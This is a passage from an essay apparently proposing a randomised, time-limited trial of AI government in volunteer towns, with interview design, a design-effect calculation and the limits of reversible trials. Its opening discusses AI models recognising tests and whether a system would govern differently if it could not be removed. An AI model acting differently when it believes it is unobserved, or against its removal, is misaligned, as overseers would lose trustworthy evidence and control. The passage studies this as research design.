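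These models are now old, and newer ones may well be better at this. A more basic limit of the study is that recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted, and neither shows that the model would then act differently. Some test questions probably also look artificial in ways that a real application for a housing grant wouldn't.

In a trial of AI government, the system might not need to work out whether it was being tested, because the end date would be public and the decisions would be real. The main question is whether it would govern differently if nobody could remove it. Researchers could compare its decisions in cases it judges to be tests with those in cases it judges to be real. A difference would be a clear warning, but finding none would be weak reassurance, because people could remove the system in both kinds of case.

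### A trial that would yield usable testimony

A more useful trial would begin with towns whose residents have voted to take part. Suppose 40 towns agree, and researchers choose 20 of them by lot. For six years, an AI system makes a defined set of binding decisions in those 20 towns, such as the town budget, building permits and who gets public housing. The other 20 keep their councils for now. Since all 40 volunteered, a later difference between the two groups can't be due to volunteering.

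To limit site selection bias, researchers could invite towns at random instead of relying on volunteers, and record how the towns that refused differed. They could also check whether people fared worse in towns where the vote had been close. Residents who voted against the trial would be some of the best witnesses, because they wouldn't have chosen the change. But enrolling them in an experiment because their neighbours voted for it is hard to justify. At the least, researchers should help them move away if they want to, and keep interviewing them if they do. Throughout the trial, people should continue to make decisions such as whether to take a child into care.

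The law that sets up the trial should fix the date when the elected council returns, so that nobody can postpone it as Britain did in Newfoundland. A body outside the towns would need the power to enforce that date and to end the trial early if it was causing serious harm. The towns should also pay former officials to keep practising, so that someone still knows how to do the work when the six years end.

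Interviewers would talk to the same residents before the draw, every year during the trial, and two, five and ten years after it ended. In the first interviews, residents would say what they value and what they expect to think of the change, which would avoid the psychedelic retreat study's reliance on memory. Later interviews should cover facts, such as how long an appeal took, as well as ratings. The company that supplies the AI shouldn't employ the interviewers or own the answers.

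The number of towns matters more than the number of interviews, because people in the same town live through the same events. If interviewers speak to *m* people in each of *k* towns, and a share *ρ* of the variation in their answers comes from differences between towns, the interviews are worth

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Suppose *ρ* is 0.05. Fifty interviews in each of 40 towns make 2,000, which are worth about 580. Ten times as many interviews in the same towns would be worth only about 770, and no number of them could be worth more than 800. Doubling the number of towns would double all of these figures.

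After the first trial, researchers could test the testimony reply directly as the 20 waiting towns took their turn. Before the change, they would give some residents a description of the new system and tell others only how people in the first 20 towns had rated it. Both groups would predict how satisfied they would be, and a few years later researchers could see which had predicted better, as Gilbert and colleagues did with speed dates. Residents who saw only the ratings might predict well, or they might predict badly because the trial had changed what people in the first towns cared about. Nobody has run this experiment on a change that large.

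The speed at which AI models improve would complicate this second stage. Claudius improved a great deal in half a year, and few towns would want a six-year-old system. If the second group got a newer one, its residents would be relying on reports about a different system. Researchers could give half of the second group the old system, if it was still safe, and see whether the reports were more accurate there.

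### What a reversible trial cannot show

Even this trial would not test the most important feature of ceding control, which is that people could not take it back. Residents would know that their council was coming back. Humans could remove the AI system and would still control the national courts, police and army. Six years is also too short for anyone to grow up knowing only AI government, and children would hear from their parents how the town used to work.

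Researchers could reduce one of these differences by varying the length of the trial. Some towns might agree to four years and others to eight or twelve, which would show whether people's reports differed with the length. If people were less content in longer trials, that would be a serious warning about a permanent arrangement. If the length made no difference, people might still feel differently about an arrangement with no end, and no trial with an end date could rule that out.

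The interviews held several years after the trial would probably be the most trustworthy, because by then people could criticise the system without depending on it for a permit or a home. They would have that independence only because the trial guaranteed the return of their own government. Nobody would have it after a permanent handover, so these witnesses' experience would differ from the one a society would be choosing.
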